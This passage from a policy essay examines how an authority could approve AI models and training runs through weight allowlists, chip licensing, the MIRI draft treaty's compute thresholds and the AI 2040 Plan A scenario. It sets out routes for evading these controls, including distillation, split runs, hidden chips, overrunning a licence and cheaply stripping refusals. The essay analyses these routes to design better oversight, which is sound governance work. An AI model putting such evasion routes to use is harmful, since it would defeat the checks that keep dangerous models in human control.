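An inference-only chip could therefore do most of the computation for reinforcement learning while an uncontrolled chip elsewhere updates the weights. The allowlist would interrupt this after the first round, because the updated model normally writes the next set of answers, and its weights aren't listed.

However, one round can be enough to make a much better model. In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its large model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for one of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

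If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 530 H100-hours and cost $1,600. Eight uncontrolled chips could do it in under three days. The new model wouldn't run on controlled chips, but it could run on the chips that trained it.

It is difficult to stop customers from collecting a model's answers as training data, because those answers look like any others. A provider could investigate customers who request huge numbers of worked solutions, though a school publisher might do the same for ordinary reasons. Controlling more of the world's chips would help more, because training a model on the answers still requires chips.

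### Is the simpler check worth the lost customisation?

Supporters of the restriction can argue that a simple rule is less likely to fail. Evaluators can misjudge a fine-tune, makers can lie about it, and a certified enclave can sign it even if it learned something harmful. If nobody may run new fine-tunes, none of these failures can put a harmful one on the list. The authority can also spend its whole budget on the few models that remain, and many users can get by with prompts and retrieval instead of fine-tuning.

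Allowing only inference simplifies the allowlist check but not the monitoring. Under the other routes, an unapproved fine-tune is mainly a problem if someone runs it. Under this one, the training itself breaks the rule, so inspectors have to look for 20-minute training jobs that current methods could easily miss. The allowlist still limits the damage, because the resulting model won't run on any chip that enforces the list.

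The restriction would also hinder safety work. Evaluators who fine-tune models to test them and university researchers who study how to make safeguards last would need provisional licences. The companies that run the named sites could decide who gets a customised model and at what price.

How much this restriction improves safety depends largely on where people would otherwise run the harmful models. A single graphics card in a home computer can run a small fine-tuned model, so a rule that exempts such cards would inconvenience hospitals while doing little to stop attackers. A model like Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes, needs at least seven 80-gigabyte chips to hold its weights. For models of that size whose worst-case versions would be dangerous, the restriction may be worth the loss of most customisation, especially if named sites can still train adapters for hospitals. For a weaker model that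 has passed worst-case testing, it would block hundreds of harmless derivatives a day and prevent very little harm.

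## Approving a new training run and its checkpoints

A newly trained model gets all its capabilities from its own training, not from a parent model. The authority therefore has no earlier approval or evaluation to rely on and no approved weights to compare the new weights with.

The chip also has to run the model long before anyone can approve it. Every training step changes the weights, so a run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 unlisted versions of the model. Approval of an early checkpoint couldn't carry over to later ones, because the model gains its abilities from the training in between.

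### One hundred checkpoints or one run

Developers save only some of these versions. If this developer saves one every 1,000 steps, the run produces 100 checkpoints. The authority could treat each one as a separate submission, at the prices and times assumed earlier.

| Test given to every checkpoint | Cost of 100 tests | Delay if training stops for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated battery | $10,000 | 12.5 days |
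| Long agent tasks | $2 million | 300 days |
| Expert-led testing | $20 million | 7.7 years |

Training could continue while evaluators test a copy, but the results would arrive late. If the run takes 50 days, it completes 2,000 steps a day. By the end of a three-day agent test, the tested copy would be six checkpoints old, and a four-week expert test would take more than half the run.

Most of these approvals would also be useless, because the developer usually wants to release only the final model and keeps the other checkpoints mainly as backups. Some of those checkpoints may be riskier than the final model, since developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training. A checkpoint from just before that stage can have most of the final model's knowledge but refuse few harmful requests.

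It makes more sense to approve the run and list only its final weights. The developer first declares a plan covering the training code, data, machines and total compute. Reviewers need to be able to ask open-ended questions at this point. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who worked on a report about frontier AI risk, describes how the evaluators couldn't ask companies for a detailed description of their training process. Their questionnaire had to stick to known concerns, so they couldn't use it to discover new ones.

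The authority then issues a provisional licence. The licence has to specify the approved code, the machines, a limit on total FLOP and an expiry date, because the weights don't exist yet and can't be identified by hash. It also has to allow for crashes and for developers going back to an earlier checkpoint to try again with different settings. The FLOP limit should include abandoned attempts, or a developer could train several models under one licence.

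During the run, attested records can show whether it follows the plan, and evaluators test the model at set points. Abilities tend to grow with each doubling of compute, so spacing the tests evenly would waste money late in the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, testing at 10²² and at each doubling after that takes seven tests, plus one at the end. Running agent tests at all eight points costs $160,000, and expert-led testing of the final model adds $200,000.

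A reassuring test result halfway through a training run isn't enough to approve the rest of it. Developers often make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, then train the model further to hold conversations and use tools. Both steps can raise its capability scores, so the authority would need to pause a run well before the model reaches the capability level the authority wants to prevent.

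A developer could abuse the licence by hiding its own programming work among the training exercises, which would let it use an unapproved model for months without releasing it. This is hard to prevent because reinforcement learning relies on huge numbers of the model's own answers to exercises, so a tight cap on the model's output would stop the training.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed rules for approving training runs come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would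 run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

The costs in the table assume the same H100 speed and rental price as before.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Under $21,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
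| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions | Over $2.1 million |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions | Over $210,000 |

Post-training means any training after a model's first main round. The draft also counts all further training of models that existed before the agreement.

In the middle band, the developer's government reports the run before it starts and provides all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country can refuse. They also check that the code uses only whitelisted methods, so the draft has an allowlist for training techniques rather than weights.

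Under Article IV, the technical body can ask for any checkpoint once the run is under way, including the final model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The article specifies no tests or passing standard, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. Article XIII would provide for evaluations of models in this band. Scher and colleagues present these evaluations mainly as a way to follow trends and adjust the thresholds. An allowlist authority would need more than that, because it has to decide on each model.

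Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the upper limit on compute slightly below the amount used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better training methods. Models trained with 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that level, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

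The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these had open weights. A treaty couldn't stop people from using the copies they already have, but it might stop them from making large modifications.

Under these thresholds, the developer of the 8-billion-parameter parent would need approval, because the model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall under the ban. O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models to test a safety method, and each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Both governments would have to approve these models too, although the technical body could make approval easier through the draft's exceptions for safe activities.

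Almost none of the example caseload would need approval. The heavy fine-tune on a billion tokens uses 1/24 of the compute at the lower threshold, and the $1 fine-tune uses about 1/20,000. Someone could remove a model's refusals without reporting anything. This fits the draft's purpose, since such a fine-tune adds little ability, but an allowlist also has to address misuse of existing models. The draft's thresholds and the allowlist could work together, with the thresholds determining which runs need review in advance and the allowlist determining which of the smaller models may run afterwards.

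### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a different deal between the same two countries. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A first stops all new training runs, probably by limiting chips to inference, according to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, a reader's summary on Substack. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Data centres that train models must enter basic facts, such as each run's size, in a public database and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim. The blogger Scott Alexander describes these rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian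 Surveillance State*, his defence of the plan.

The plan leaves existing open-weight models alone but bans training new ones after 2030. Instead, companies publish the research behind each model so that anyone with the same compute could train something comparable. The companies all work under a shared limit on compute. The plan projects that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

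Outsiders would be unable to fine-tune a new model without its developer's help, so an allowlist authority should have fewer derivatives to approve. But ten companies that each train their own version of the same model would submit ten new models, and none could inherit approval from another.

Alexander accepts that the ban on new open weights is a real loss of freedom. He thinks new open weights might disappear anyway, because a company that has spent $10 billion on a model may not want to give it away. He also worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish algorithms. One of the plan's authors has since said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, which makes the ban look hard to justify.

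That concession came in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique whose main objection is that the plan makes training visible without settling how governments would decide which training to allow. The critique quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban.

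The critic argued that an international agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. The author replied that even case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present situation if all the research were public, and invited a better proposal. The critic answered that neither government would sign without clearer rules, because the plan also gives each country the power to destroy the other's computing.

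The critic is right that a developer about to spend millions or billions of dollars on a training run needs to know who approves it and what happens if the approvers disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a run in the middle band can't start unless both countries approve it, so a disagreement blocks the run. However, either country could use that veto to hold back a commercial rival.

The 2031 episode would be hard to handle under any weight allowlist. A model that learns on the job changes its weights as people use it, so it never has a final version to list. The authority could approve a frozen copy, which could no longer learn from use, or approve the learning method and accept weights that nobody has tested.

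The critic also fears that governments could read nearly everything people ask an AI. The critic says Plan A caps consumer services that store no data at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. Without new open-weight models, people couldn't move sensitive work to an equally good model on their own machines. Alexander compares the chip rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a surveillance state. The comparison works well for registering chip factories, but less well for monitoring traffic inside data centres.

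### When less compute does the same work

Compute limits weaken as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls r times a year, a result that now takes C FLOP will fit under a limit of L after

years = log(C / L) / log(r)

Scher and colleagues use research into past progress to estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after log(100) / log(3) = 4.2 years. A developer could then reproduce a model from the top of the monitored band without telling anyone. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, the same drop would take 1.7 years.

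| Compute needed today | Under 10²⁴ at 3× a year | Under 10²² at 3× a year | Under 10²⁴ at 16× a year | Under 10²² at 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Now | 4.2 years | Now | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (gpt-oss-120b) | 1.5 years | 5.7 years | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (an assumed frontier run) | 6.3 years | 10.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |

The higher rate is an assumption, chosen to test the limits against much faster progress. The lower rate is an average, and progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. According to the research behind it, the transformer, the design that most language models use, gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute on its own, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Alexander reports that the price of a token falls about 40-fold a year, but prices also depend on chips and competition, so this doesn't measure savings in training compute.

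Progress could also be slower for small runs than for large ones. In a discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader claimed, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a 10²² run won't catch up as quickly as the table suggests.

The thresholds could be lowered each year in response. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. If the thresholds fell by a factor of three each year, the lower one would be about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years, and the heavy fine-tunes in the caseload would need approval from both governments. The largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100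 chips to be quite difficult to find.

They therefore propose restricting research as well. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. They call this regrettable but necessary, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it requires companies to publish their algorithms. Publication helps regulators notice a breakthrough, but it also helps everyone else use it. The scenario concedes that the learning method in the 2031 episode would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* says tradable quotas are preferable where possible, but that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up as quotas.

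One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion favours a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithmic progress continue more slowly. They think it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Regulators would at least not have to decide which ideas researchers may share.

### Split runs and undeclared training

A developer could also split a large run into small ones. A hundred successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP on the same weights add up to almost 10²⁴, and none of them is large enough to report. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft, which define and limit training runs, don't specify when several runs count as one.

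The draft relies on its hardware limit to make this slow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be at a monitored site, and 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at an optimistic speed. But in one year they could reach half of that, which is 50 times the reporting threshold.

An allowlist is a better remedy because each new run has to start from some set of weights, and a controlled chip will load them only if they are on the list or under a licence. The authority can add the compute of every earlier run to that of the new one and refuse a licence if the total is too high. This is the same principle as measuring a derivative from its last fully evaluated ancestor.

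Several groups of chips could also work on one model at once. The MIRI draft counts chips as a single group if their owners network them to work together, and it restricts research into training methods that would let developers avoid monitored sites. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, which Alexander finds reassuring. But if a frontier run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit.

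A developer could also cheat by getting a licence for 5 × 10²³ FLOP and training beyond that limit. A licensing circuit like Petrie's could stop the chips when their allowance runs out. The authority could also check the run afterwards by repeating part of it, as Shavit proposed. In a run with 100 checkpoints, repeating one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints takes 1% of the original training compute. If the developer copies the last checkpoint and continues training on unregistered chips, the new weights won't run on controlled chips.

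Hidden chips are a bigger problem when the developer is a government. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the plan's monitoring would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it could audit. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, up to 15,000 could be outside those sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 15,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 hours, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them more than five years. This level of monitoring therefore protects a high limit much better than a low one. *Additional research for Plan A* says there is still substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

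### Training on a listed model's answers

Distillation gets around compute limits without breaking them, because collecting a listed model's answers is ordinary inference and training on them takes little compute. Under the earlier assumptions, DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, mostly written by R1, which took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

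This is 13 times below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The authority could also count the compute that the larger model used to write the answers. If that model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, writing 4 billion tokens takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the total is still nine times below the threshold.

Counting the compute used to train the larger model would solve this problem. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so any model trained on its answers would exceed the upper limit. But AI-written text is common on the web, so a strict version of the rule would also catch developers who never meant to copy anything. A rule covering only deliberate distillation would be fairer, but it would depend on developers admitting to it. Inspectors who can read all the training data might recognise another model's answers, but the MIRI draft gives them that access only above 10²² FLOP.

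Distillation matters less for a treaty against superintelligence than for an allowlist. A distilled model is usually no more capable than the original, so distillation mainly spreads abilities that already exist. The danger for an allowlist is that the distilled model may have the original's knowledge without its refusals.

When someone submits such a copy, the compute figure would be a misleading guide to how thoroughly the authority should test it. A distilled model that cost $1,600 to train could look like an ordinary heavy fine-tune. If the developer names the model that wrote the training data, the authority can give the copy the same tests as that model. If the developer doesn't name it, a high score on the automated battery should be enough to send the copy to the experts, however little compute the developer reports.
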